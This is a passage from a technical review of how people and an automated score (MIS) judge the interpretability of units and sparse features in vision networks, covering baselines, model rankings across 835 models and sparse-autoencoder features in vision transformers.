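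Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version using test images with less extreme activations. They kept the same examples but took the strongly activating test image from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations. Even at the 99th percentile, about 13,000 images activate the unit more strongly than the test image does.

Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling after that. With synthetic examples, people were already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The size of the drop was only weakly related to a unit's original score, so units that were easy in the standard task did not necessarily stay easy.

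The harder task could be unfair if, for example, a unit responds to dogs at the top of its range and to something else lower down, because examples from the top would not prepare anyone for the test images. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which could indicate separate kinds of response, and found a single smooth peak. This is limited evidence that the task is fair, because the check used 15 units from GoogLeNet, while the harder task used ResNets, and a smooth distribution can still contain a mixture of different kinds of images.

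Whether the test is fair in this sense hardly matters, though, to someone who wants to know what a unit does. If a unit responds to different things at different strengths, a person who has seen only its top images doesn't understand its behaviour on most of the images that activate it. The harder test images also have less extreme activations at both ends, so the two options are more alike, and even someone who understands the unit well would make more mistakes. The experiment can't separate these two causes of mistakes.

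### Which units score well

The models had similar averages, but units within a single model varied a great deal. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that would explain the variation, starting with the depth of a unit's layer. The published conference version gives each model's rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average score. It was 0.64 for the CLIP ViT and 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet, so people understood their later layers better. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.16 for the versions trained on ImageNet, and no other model had a significant correlation.

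The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to understand and early ones harder. If so, training can affect individual layers even when models have equal averages, and someone who cares only about late layers might prefer a CLIP model. However, the CLIP versions also have a different training objective, so dataset size may not be the cause.

The researchers also tested whether a unit is easier to understand when its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, since this might help people see what it responds to. They measured the local contrast of each unit's activation map, which is high when strong and weak responses lie side by side. Across the CNNs, the rank correlation between local contrast and the human score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. With about 84 units per model, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either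 direction.

They also tested whether units that are seldom active are easier to understand, assuming that such units respond to something specific. They measured inactivity both as the share of positions in a unit's activation map with no positive response and as the share of images that produce no positive response anywhere in the map. Neither measure was clearly related to the human score.

Noise in the scores probably doesn't explain these null results. With 30 answers per unit, a score of 80% correct has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel), which automates the task, estimates that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of 0.82 with the human scores. Noise of that size would slightly weaken a strong relationship but not hide it.

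### A control with uninformative examples

All these scores rest on the assumption that someone who doesn't understand a unit would get 50%. In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested this assumption on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 (the version of ViT-B with 32-pixel patches). They suspected that people were solving many trials by elimination, as some of Borowski's participants had reported doing. In one trial from the nine-model study, it is hard to say what the strongly activating examples have in common, but the weakly activating ones make it clear that the unit does not respond to corn. One test image shows corn, so the other must be the right answer.

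For the control, Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, around rank 25,000 of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so people would score 50% if the task measured only their knowledge of what activates it.

They scored higher on both models. On ResNet-50, 62 people got 60.0% of 2,480 trials right (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). On ViT-B/32, 46 people got 53.6% of 1,840 trials right (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Borowski's participants were near chance on GoogLeNet when they saw no examples of either kind, which suggests that the weakly activating examples provide most of the extra information. This comparison is only indirect because the networks differ.

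The 6.4-point gap between the two baselines is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 1.5 points if all trials were independent, and is probably somewhat larger because each person answered 40 trials. Elimination therefore seems to work better on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32, and Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from the task cannot be compared across architectures.

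Most people who ask what a unit represents want to know what activates it. A person who answers by elimination uses knowledge of what suppresses the unit, which is arguably also a form of understanding. A score that mixes these two kinds of knowledge in proportions that differ between models is hard to interpret.

### Does the order reverse?

Colin and colleagues go further and argue that subtracting the baselines reverses the published order. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but after the subtraction ResNet-50 has 23.0 points and ViT-B/32 has 26.4.

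Neither ranking is reliable, because both gaps are within the sampling error. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the pilot, the average over 84 units has a standard error of 15/√84, or about 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times as large, about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±4.5 points. ResNet-50's published lead of 3 points is well inside that margin.

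Subtracting the baselines adds their sampling errors, about 1.0 point for ResNet-50 and 1.2 for ViT-B/32. The standard error of the corrected difference rises to about 2.8 points and the margin of error to ±5.4, so the ViT's lead of 3.4 points could also be due to chance. The study would have needed about 400 units per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, even without baseline correction.

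Subtraction also handicaps the model with the higher baseline. ResNet-50 can gain at most 40 points above its baseline of 60.0%, while ViT-B/32 can gain 46.4. A simple model of guessing takes this into account. Suppose a person recognises what activates the unit in a share k of trials and always answers those correctly. In the remaining trials they fall back on elimination and guesswork, and succeed at the baseline rate b. Their overall score is then

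s = k + (1 − k)b, so that k = (s − b) / (1 − b).

For ResNet-50, k is 23/40, or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32 it is 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| Baseline with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% | 6.4 |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 | −3.4 |
| Share of the room above baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% | 0.6 |

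On this measure the two models are practically tied. With the usual baseline of 50%, the same formula would give 66% for ResNet-50 and 60% for ViT-B/32. The control experiment therefore removes ResNet-50's apparent lead, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is ahead.

The formula applies one baseline to all of a model's units, even though elimination may work mainly on units that people also understand directly. It also assumes that people use elimination equally well in both versions of the task. In the control, the middling images could have distracted them, or the lack of useful examples could have made them rely on elimination more than usual. Measuring a baseline for each unit with the same participants would address some of these problems.

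The other seven models have no measured baselines. Their published scores are close together, so baseline differences of about 6 points could change most of the ranking. The finding that scale brought no large improvement is less sensitive to these differences because it doesn't depend on the exact order. Still, a newer model with an unusually low baseline could have a real advantage that the raw scores don't show.

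Colin and colleagues responded by asking people to locate or describe what a feature responds to, instead of choosing between two images. The automated version of the task still requires that choice. It compares each test image with both the strongly and the weakly activating examples, so it can also get the right answer by elimination.

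## An automated score applied to 835 models

The human tests of nine models cost roughly $16 per unit. At that price, testing every unit of several hundred models would cost more than a billion dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant in the forced-choice task with a program that compares images. They computed the resulting Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) for more than 70 million units in 835 models.

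### From image similarities to a score

Each task has the same kinds of images as a human trial: strongly activating examples (E⁺), weakly activating examples (E⁻) and one test image of each kind (q⁺ and q⁻). Computing a unit's score takes five steps.

1. Measure the similarity f(q, e) between each test image q and each example e.
2. Average the similarities over each set of nine examples, which gives s(q, E⁺) and s(q, E⁻).
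3. For each test image, compute Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻). This is positive if the image looks more like the strongly activating examples.
4. Turn the difference between the two test images into a probability of choosing correctly, p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]).
5. Average p over 20 tasks with different images.

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when x is zero, which here means the similarities favour neither answer. The constant α sets how quickly the probability approaches 1 as the difference grows.

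DreamSim, the judge model, computes the similarities. It passes two images through several pretrained vision models, some trained in the style of CLIP, and takes the cosine similarity of the resulting feature vectors. Its developers fine-tuned these models to agree with people's judgements of which images look alike.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating examples and 0.25 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has 0.30 and 0.40. Then Δ(q⁺) = 0.35 and Δ(q⁻) = −0.10, so their difference is 0.45.

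Zimmermann and colleagues set α to 0.16 so that the scores of a random 5% of the human-tested units covered about the same range as the human scores. If α multiplies the difference, as in the printed formula, the example's score is σ(0.072), or 0.52. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 4, and the highest possible score would be σ(0.64), or 0.65. But the reported model averages are between 0.80 and 0.91, and the best units average 0.99.

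The preprint, the workshop version and the final conference paper all show multiplication by 0.16, but the reported scores make sense if the program divides by 0.16 instead. The example then gives σ(2.81), or 0.94. An average of 0.99 would need a difference of about 0.74, which is possible for similarities of this kind. So 0.16 is almost certainly a divisor, and the calculations below treat it as one.

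A second possible error when recomputing the scores is to use DreamSim's output as a similarity. Its public code returns a distance, which is higher for images that differ more. If the distance is one minus the similarity, putting it directly into the formula reverses every sign, and the example comes out at 0.06 instead of 0.94.

A unit needs large differences in similarity to get a high MIS, so the score is not a percentage of correct answers, although it has the same range as one. If the difference were 0.10 in all 20 tasks, the program would pick the right image every time, but the unit would score only σ(0.625), or 0.65.

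### How much of the score comes from elimination

Rearranging the difference in step 4 separates the two ways of solving the task:

Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)].

The first bracket measures how much better q⁺ matches the strongly activating examples than q⁻ does. The second measures how much better q⁻ matches the weakly activating ones, which people use when they answer by elimination. In the example above, the brackets are 0.30 and 0.15, so a third of the evidence comes from elimination.

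That share can be much larger. Suppose both test images have a similarity of 0.30 to the strongly activating examples, so those examples don't help distinguish them. The weakly activating examples are all cornfields, and so is q⁻, which has a similarity of 0.50 to them, compared with 0.10 for q⁺. The first bracket is zero and the second is 0.40, so p is σ(2.5), or 0.92. This is higher than the average unit's score in any of the 835 models, even though the calculation contains no information about what activates the unit.

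The control that Colin and colleagues ran with human participants would be easy to repeat here, since it only requires replacing the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones. The survey has no such baseline, so nobody knows whether elimination contributes more to the scores of some model families than others.

### Agreement with human scores

Across all the units with human scores, the correlation between the MIS and the human score was 0.80. Noise in the human scores limits this correlation to 0.82, so a better judge model could raise it only slightly on this dataset. The researchers say that further progress may require more human answers.

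The model averages agreed even more closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.94. However, the comparison covers 14 conditions, because two of the nine models appear in several settings. The human averages in the chart range from about 0.6 to 0.9 across these conditions, but all nine models scored around 0.8 in the standard task. Much of the correlation therefore probably reflects the difference between easy and hard versions of the task, which any reasonable measure would detect. It is weaker evidence that the MIS can order models whose human scores differ by two or three points.

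The researchers' comparison of similarity measures supports this reading. They recomputed the scores with two older measures, LPIPS (here using AlexNet features) and DISTS (using VGG-16 features). Both did as well as DreamSim on model averages, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but much worse on single units, with correlations of about 0.5 for LPIPS and 0.7 for DISTS. A measure can evidently be poor at predicting which units people understand and still reproduce the model averages almost perfectly.

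The MIS still correlated strongly with the human averages (Pearson correlation of 0.95) when synthetic example images replaced photographs, even though the researchers had not adjusted α for these images.

The best evidence for the score comes from a new experiment, for which predictions were made before any answers were collected. The experiment used the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, chosen from all the units nobody had tested yet. The highest group had an average MIS of 0.99 in both models, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 people on Mechanical Turk did the standard task with these units.

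People scored highest on the units predicted to be easiest and lowest on those predicted to be hardest. Randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell in between, and the differences were statistically significant. The human averages were also close to the predicted values. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.85 over the newly tested units, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation.

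So the MIS can identify which units in a CNN people will and won't understand, at least when the test images are extreme. But the experiment compared units within a model and didn't include a transformer. Ranking models also requires that the judge isn't biased toward units from any model family.

### The ranking of 835 models

The survey included the nine models from the human study, a second adversarially robust ResNet-50 and 825 models from timm. Evaluating one model on a single graphics processor took less than an hour on average. Most of that time went into running the ImageNet training images through the model to find the ones that activate each unit most and least. The DreamSim features of these images don't depend on the model, so the researchers could compute them once and reuse them.

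The ranking excludes the first and last layers of each model, as well as units that give practically the same output for every training image. These constant units are rare in most models. 256 models had none, but they made up more than 1% of the units in 89 models and more than 5% in 22. Excluding them is sensible, since they have no behaviour to understand, but it means that a model isn't ranked lower for having many dead units.

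Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest at 0.908, slightly ahead of a ResNet-34 trained with a short modern recipe, at 0.904. GoogLeNet's score covered nearly all its units, so the narrow choice of layers in the human study probably doesn't explain its good result there. Among the nine models from the human study, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored lowest, followed by ConvNeXt-B and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32.

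Most models in the middle of the ranking have similar scores, and the larger differences are at its two ends. The best units score about the same across models, with a 95th percentile of around 0.95 in most of them. The models differ mainly in their worst units. Zimmermann and colleagues examined the full score distributions of 15 models, five each with low, medium and high variability. In the low- and medium-variability models, the scores formed a single peak with a tail towards lower values. The high-variability models had a second, smaller peak slightly above 0.5, where the judge can barely tell the test images apart.

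If a group of low-scoring units makes up a share t of a model and averages 0.55, while the other units average 0.90, the model's average is 0.90 − 0.35t. When t is 20%, the average is 0.83, low enough to move a model from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. But the model would be just as good as one without the group for someone who wants to study the other 80% of its units.

The four most variable models were three versions of ResMLP and one gMixer. Like a ViT, these networks cut the image into patches, but they exchange information between patches through linear layers with fixed weights instead of attention. Three of the four hard units that the researchers show from these models come from these patch-mixing layers. Each output of such a layer corresponds to a position in the image rather than a visual feature, which may be why the images that activate it most have nothing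 visible in common. If so, the low score reflects the choice of what to count as a unit more than how understandable the network is.

The survey is less informative about training recipes than its size suggests. It includes more than fifteen versions of ResNet-50 trained with different recipes, but the paper doesn't report a comparison among them, which would have held the architecture constant. It also doesn't report averages for model families. It does report that the size of the input images had no relation to the score.

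The survey describes all its models as at least fine-tuned on ImageNet, so most of its CLIP and masked-image models are versions later adapted to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says its group's work shows that the interpretability of units doesn't improve in visual foundation models and may even decrease. The survey is only indirect evidence for this, because fine-tuning can change the units.

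### More accurate models score lower

Across the survey, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower MIS. The chart in the final paper shows a Pearson correlation of −0.54 and a rank correlation of −0.59, but the text gives −0.50 and −0.55. The workshop version has the same mismatch. Either way, the relationship is moderate, so accuracy would account for about 25% to 30% of the variation in model averages.

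The nine-model study found no relation between accuracy and human scores. Nine models are too few to reliably show a correlation of this size, so the two results don't conflict. If the true correlation were −0.54, 95% of nine-model samples would give a correlation between −0.89 and 0.19. Colin and colleagues later found no correlation between task performance and the human interpretability of sparse features, but with six models they had even less chance of detecting one.

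More accurate models tend to be newer and larger, with more pretraining data and different kinds of layers, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself makes units harder to understand. Many of the 835 models are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated models would.

Zimmermann and colleagues also list the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and MIS. Six of them are in this table.

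| Model | Family | ImageNet accuracy | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | CNN | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34, short modern recipe | CNN | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | CNN | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | ViT | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B with 8-pixel patches | ViT | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | Hybrid | 88.1% | 0.864 |

(The full list has two values, 0.985 and 0.39, that lie far outside the range of the model averages and must be misprints.)

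Someone choosing a model could gain most of this accuracy with very little loss in MIS. Going from GoogLeNet to the ResNet-50 adds 12 percentage points of accuracy and lowers the MIS by 0.007. EVA-02 small, a ViT that learned to fill in hidden patches before its training on labels, adds another 4.5 points and lowers the MIS by a further 0.011. The last 2.4 points lower it by 0.026, more than the first two steps combined. These are the most favourable models in the survey, so they don't describe the typical trade-off, but they show that an accurate transformer can score nearly as well as the best CNN.

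### Layer type, depth and width

Units in linear layers scored highest on average, followed by those in convolutions, batch normalisation and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a single image. The differences are small but statistically significant, as expected with so many units.

These averages are hard to turn into a ranking of families because the survey sampled different kinds of layers in each. According to its captions, it took units in vision transformers only from the linear layers in the attention heads, but in CNNs it included convolutions and normalisation layers. The lower-scoring normalisation layers therefore count towards a CNN's average but not a transformer's. If the survey had sampled every kind of layer in both families, the transformers might well have scored lower.

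Deeper layers tended to score higher, but the average score started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, and then rose until it dropped again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the reported rank correlation between depth and score was 0.85. The researchers calculated this from the means of 30 groups of layers sorted by depth, which removes most of the variation between layers. Across individual convolutional and linear layers, the correlation was 0.43. It was similar for layer normalisation, a little lower for batch normalisation, and about zero for group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels.

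The human study fits this only partly, since depth had a significant effect in just a few of its nine models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar late drop in a DINO model tested on bird photographs. Two other interpretability scores, one using explanations written by a language model, peaked before the last layer.

If units are hard to interpret because of superposition, wider layers should have clearer units. The survey offers some support for this. When the researchers divided convolutional and linear layers into five groups by their width relative to other layers in the same network, the Pearson correlation between width and score was 0.94, but that is over only five points. For individual layers it was 0.26, so width would account for about 7% of the variation in scores. In batch normalisation layers, the correlation was only 0.06.

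Zimmermann and colleagues take the result as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable. They also note that depth may confound this result, because later layers are often wider. Bau and colleagues' retrained AlexNets give some independent support, since widening the last layer increased the number of concepts it detected, up to a point.

### Sparse features on the same scale

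The MIS works for any direction in a layer's activations, so Zimmermann and colleagues also applied it to sparse features. In one GoogLeNet layer, the original units already averaged 0.912, and features from sparse autoencoders with various settings averaged about the same. A newer type of autoencoder, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, reconstructed the layer better at the same sparsity, but its features scored no higher.

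Sparse features helped more in a ResNet-50 layer whose original units averaged only 0.854. With ten times as many features as units, the average rose to between 0.892 and 0.922, depending on the sparsity penalty. It was higher with stronger penalties, which cut the number of active features per image, but levelled off once that number had fallen from 233 to about 41. One would expect the larger gain in this layer if sparse autoencoders separate mixed features, since a layer with few mixed units has little to gain.

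The experiment tested only two layers, both in CNNs, so it can't show whether sparse features would change the ranking of models. Whether sparse features do better may also depend on the score. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the DINO model's original activations did better than sparse features on one measure and worse on the other.

### Scores during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes over the data) and computed the MIS after each one. Before training, the average MIS was already above the chance level of 0.5. Many of the untrained units seem to respond to colour, which makes their most activating images look alike.

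The average score peaked at about 0.93 after one epoch, then fell for the rest of the run as accuracy rose. That peak is higher than the average score of any of the 835 finished models, so by this measure, the most interpretable network in the study had trained for only one epoch.

The researchers' explanation is that a network first learns simple features that people recognise easily and that help a little with many classes. Blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. Later in training, units respond to more complex combinations of features, which distinguish the classes better but are harder to recognise from a few images. The paper shows several units whose scores fell sharply, and their top images share an obvious visual property after the first epoch but a much less clear one after the last.

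Most of the early rise came from the later layers, and the earliest layers hardly improved. The workshop version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), attributes the rise mainly to the last batch normalisation layer in each block. The final version drops this claim and finds no general difference between convolutions and batch normalisation.

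The experiment covers one architecture, one recipe and one run. In the survey, accurate and inaccurate models differ in many other ways, but here the architecture and data stay the same and the score still falls as accuracy rises. This result is also a reason to doubt that a high MIS should be a goal in itself. A unit that responds to blue is easy to understand, but it explains little about how a network tells one species of fish from another.

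### Less extreme test images

Like the standard human task, the MIS uses test images from the extremes of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the survey with test images from the 98th and 2nd percentiles. At the 98th percentile, about 26,000 ImageNet training images activate the unit more strongly than the test image.

Every model's average then fell below 0.80, the level of the worst models in the standard version, and the order of the models changed. The table shows how the nine models from the human study rank relative to one another in the two charts.

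| Model | Extreme test images | 98th and 2nd percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 4 | 5 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5 | 3 |
| DenseNet-201 | 6 | 4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 9 | 8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83. GoogLeNet is first in both columns, and the two transformers and ConvNeXt-B are at the bottom of both, so these positions don't depend on the choice of test images. The order of the models in between does depend on it. For example, the standard ResNet-50 ranks above its adversarially robust version with extreme images and below it with more ordinary ones.

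The lower scores have the same two possible causes as in the human experiment. With the MIS, a third possible cause is that DreamSim may approximate human answers less well when the differences are subtle, because Zimmermann and colleagues had set α using human answers and validated the score mainly on extreme images.

### Later uses of the score

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, used the MIS to test a theory about when single units come to represent single properties of the world. If two networks have learned the same properties in this way, an interpretable unit in one should have a counterpart in the other. They compared VGG-19, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a small DINOv2 model. For each unit in a late layer, they found the unit in another model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 50,000 ImageNet images.

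Units with a higher MIS had closer counterparts in all twelve pairings (each of the four models against each of the other three). The relationship was weaker in three language models, where a text-similarity measure replaced DreamSim. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were small (0.16 and 0.14) and not statistically significant.

The result suggests that the MIS reflects something that different vision models share. It may not confirm the theory, because DreamSim, which judges how similar the images are, is also made of vision models. DreamSim will rate the images that activate a unit as similar if its own models represent the feature those images have in common. A feature that most vision models learn would then get a high MIS and have close counterparts in other models, whether or not people find it clear. The study also doesn't report model averages,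 so it doesn't show where DINOv2 would rank.

A more ambitious use would be to train models for a high score. Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed this in the nine-model study, before an automated measure existed. The MIS can't serve directly as a training objective, because training requires calculating how a small change in the weights would change the score. The MIS depends on which images rank highest for a unit, and that ranking changes in jumps. In the 2024 paper, the researchers name a smooth approximation as a next step. They also warn that optimising for the score could produce models that score well but are still hard for people to understand. The early peak in their own training run suggests this might happen, for example, if a network raised its score by keeping simple colour detectors.

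Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained a ViT with an objective that encourages nearby units to behave alike. This did not make single neurons respond to fewer things. But when they transplanted the activations of a cluster of neighbouring units from one run of the network to another, this was 2.79 times as effective at producing the corresponding output as transplanting a random set of the same size. They argue that scores for single neurons do not capture this kind of improvement. If they are right, a model could become easier to analyse in groups of units without ranking higher on a score based on the average unit.

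## Human tests of sparse features in vision foundation models

Most of the scores so far are for single units, so a model that spreads clear features over several units could still rank low. Bau and colleagues found in their rotation experiment that single units match more labelled concepts than random directions do. Directions learned from the activations might match more than either.

### Single units against learned directions

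Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used clustering to search for more interpretable directions. They grouped images by their activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and used the centre of each group to define a direction. They scored each direction, and each of the layer's 256 units, by the LPIPS similarity of its five most activating images. The directions scored higher than both the units and the features from a small sparse autoencoder.

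The directions also did better in a simulated forced-choice task, in which a program picked the test image closest to the strongly activating examples. The program didn't use weakly activating examples, so elimination can't explain the result.

No person judged these directions, however. Klindt's team checked the program against the human answers from the nine-model study, which all concern single units. The program predicted those answers moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1). It predicted them less well in later layers.

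Klindt and colleagues then repeated the comparison on an untrained network and found that its clusters were already more interpretable than its units. This is expected, because similar photographs produce similar activations even in a random network, and clustering groups them together. The advantage of learned directions is therefore not by itself evidence that training created clear features. Training mainly changed what the images that activate a unit or direction had in common. Colour predicted these images well before training, but class labels predicted them better afterwards.

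Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, made the comparison with people. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 images that activate the unit most and factorised the layer's activations A on those images:

A ≈ ZDᵀ, where no entry of Z or D is negative.

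The ten columns of D are the learned directions, and Z records how strongly each image uses each direction. The unit's counterpart was the direction that was most often the strongest on the 300 images. On average, the counterparts influenced the network's class scores at least as much as the units did.

Participants did the forced-choice task with either units or directions. The last two experiments made it harder to answer by elimination by taking the contrasting images from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating images or from related classes.

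| Network | Contrasting images | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any class | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Same or related classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Same or related classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with learned directions than with single units in all three experiments. On ResNet-50, the advantage nearly doubled when the contrasting images came from matching classes, so it probably didn't come from participants eliminating wrong answers, although the researchers judged that this control worked only partly. Directions from deeper layers were easier to understand in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38). For single units, the relationship with depth was weaker and not significant after correction.

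The choice of unit also changed the comparison between the networks. They were practically tied on single units, but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points on learned directions. (On single units, the MIS had put VGG-16 slightly ahead, at 0.893 against 0.874.) Colin and colleagues' explanation is that ResNet-50 has more superposition, so testing its units one at a time underrates it. To check this, they measured how concentrated each learned direction is on a few units, using the Hoyer index for a list x of n non-negative numbers:

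H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1).

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the numbers and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four numbers, the index is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1). A direction with an index near 1 lies almost entirely along a single unit. The average index was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16, so ResNet-50's directions are spread over somewhat more units.

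The p-value of 0.016 overstates the evidence for ResNet-50's lead. It comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.03. The test also accounts for variation among participants but not for the choice of 80 directions from each network. If directions vary as much as single units did in the pilot of the nine-model study (a standard deviation of 15 points), that choice alone gives the difference between networks a margin of error of about ±4.6 points. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the choice of unit can affect a ranking than that ResNet-50 is the clearer network.

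The 2024 study didn't include an untrained network. People might prefer learned directions in a network with random weights too, because factorisation, like clustering, groups images with similar activations. The human results do show that people find these directions easier to understand in trained CNNs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar advantage in AlexNet for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

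### Sparse features from six transformers

The factorisation needs activations that are never negative, which CNNs provide but transformers generally don't. In their 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead. Two of the models, ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-B/16, were trained with supervision. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models of ViT-B size.

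For each model, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the last layer's patch vectors from all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. This version of the autoencoder keeps the 38 largest coefficients for each patch and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing the coefficients. The dictionary has ten times as many features as the layer has units, or 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other models.

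Most features in such a dictionary matter little for any given prediction, and a random draw might pick features with very different roles in different models. Colin's team therefore chose features using the same 559 images for every model, one for each of the broader categories that group ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classification head on each model and found the three features that contributed most to its prediction for each image. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. They left out features active on more than 10% of patches.

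This gives 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per model. Some features came up for several images, so there are fewer distinct features, from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the supervised ViT-B, and nearly 6,000 across all models. A pilot on DINOv2 suggested that a model's average depends more on how many features people judge than on how many answers each feature gets. The team therefore tested far more features than the nine-model study had, with far fewer answers for each.

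### Locating a feature and describing it

Participants saw the same hints in both tasks: a synthetic image made to activate the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, an attribution method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and measures how the feature's activation changes.

The **localizability** task shows a new photograph and asks the participant to click where they expect the feature to be. The score depends on the RISE heatmap of that photograph, which the participant doesn't see. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

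s = 0.5 − 0.5 · (p_μ − p) / p_μ, if p < p_μ,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise.

Suppose the mean activation lies at the 70th percentile of the heatmap and the participant clicks at the 85th. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile would score 0.25, and a click on the hottest pixel would score 1.

Colin and colleagues call this scale chance-anchored because a click at the mean always scores 0.5. In the first version of their paper, Colin and colleagues also stated that random clicks would average 0.5, which is wrong for most heatmaps. A random click falls below the mean with probability p_μ and then scores 0.25 on average. Otherwise it averages 0.75. The expected score is

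0.25p_μ + 0.75(1 − p_μ) = 0.75 − 0.5p_μ,

or 0.40 in the example. The later version drops the claim. For a feature with one small hot spot, the mean lies at a high percentile and random clicks score even lower, so the chance level still differs between features and possibly between models.

People who don't understand a feature will probably click on the main object rather than at random, and this may work well because the team selected features that matter for the classification. The study lacks a control with uninformative hints like the one the same team ran for the forced-choice task.

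In the **semanticity** task, participants describe the feature in a few words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions in two ways:

- **Plausibility** is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the description and small crops around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with crops from a different feature average 0.19.
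- **Agreement** is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, according to a language model that compares sentences.

This task used about 300 features per model, drawn evenly from the whole range of localizability scores. Across both tasks, about 13,400 answers from 377 people passed the quality checks.

### Foundation models below the supervised ViT-B

The table gives each model's median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100, and its average confidence rating.

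| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Image-text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

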